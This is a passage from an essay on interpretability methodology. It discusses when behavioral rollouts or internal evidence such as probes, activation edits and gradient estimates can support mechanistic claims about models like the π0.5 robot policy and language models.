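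Šekrst and Geld consider this the best standard available, but they point out that a behavioral test can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. In another experiment, a description of a model's internal state included the statement that even numbers were rewarded. Researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and converted the difference into an activation edit, which changed the model's choices. This shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a copy of the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. All of these would respond to the edit in the same way.

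The other position is that a behavioral check is necessary but needs support from evidence inside the network. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't define a "true" mechanistic explanation, so they argue from several observations, including that the layer as a whole contributes little and that the learned direction depends on a part the output weights discard. They could not have learned either fact from the model's answers after the patch.

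This second position is more convincing for claims about mechanism, because these claims are about what the network does when nobody edits it. Injection made π0.5 retrace an old path almost every time, but that didn't show that the unedited policy works by retracing paths. If the claim is only that adding a certain direction makes the arm hover, rollouts with good controls are enough, and it doesn't matter whether the edit acts through a pathway the network normally uses or a dormant one.

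Two mechanisms can produce the same behavior in every scene a researcher has tested and different behavior in the next one, as π0.5's two routes from instruction to action did once someone moved the objects. Knowing which mechanism a robot uses can therefore help predict how it will behave in a new kitchen.

For a direction that supposedly makes the arm approach objects, a few fairly easy checks could provide the internal evidence. Activation along the direction should vary in unedited runs, and it should do so when the arm approaches something. Later components should respond to the direction, and blocking their access to it should remove the edit's effect. In the Sokoban agent, researchers went further and identified the weights that extend a route.

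Internal evidence isn't enough by itself either, as the misleading probe for π0.5's instructions showed.

### Claims that need no rollout

Single forward passes can settle some questions. A probe with suitable controls can show whether a layer contains certain information, and editing the model's activations or weights can show how its next output changes for a given input. The Dallas example needed no rollout because the claim was about one answer.

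For claims of this kind, even the forward pass with the edit is sometimes unnecessary. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, estimate an edit's effect on a language model's output from the gradient:

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

where *H* is the activations, Δ(*H*) is the change that the edit makes to them, and ∇*F* describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from how a feature's activity correlates with the output were right in only 17–35%. In one example, the model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it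 ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

Gradients can fail in other networks, as they did for π0.5 in Wulff and Cangelosi's study, so a researcher should check a sample of the estimates with actual edits.

Some single-pass results hold for whole episodes. For example, editing the backbone output that π0.5 discards can't affect any action, whatever the robot encounters. A single recorded step can also refute a general claim. The claim that π0.5 ignores direction words is false if swapping "left" and "right" changes the predicted action at even one step, provided the random noise is the same in both passes. It is much harder to prove from recordings that a policy never uses some piece of information, because the recordings may not include the situations in which the policy needs it.
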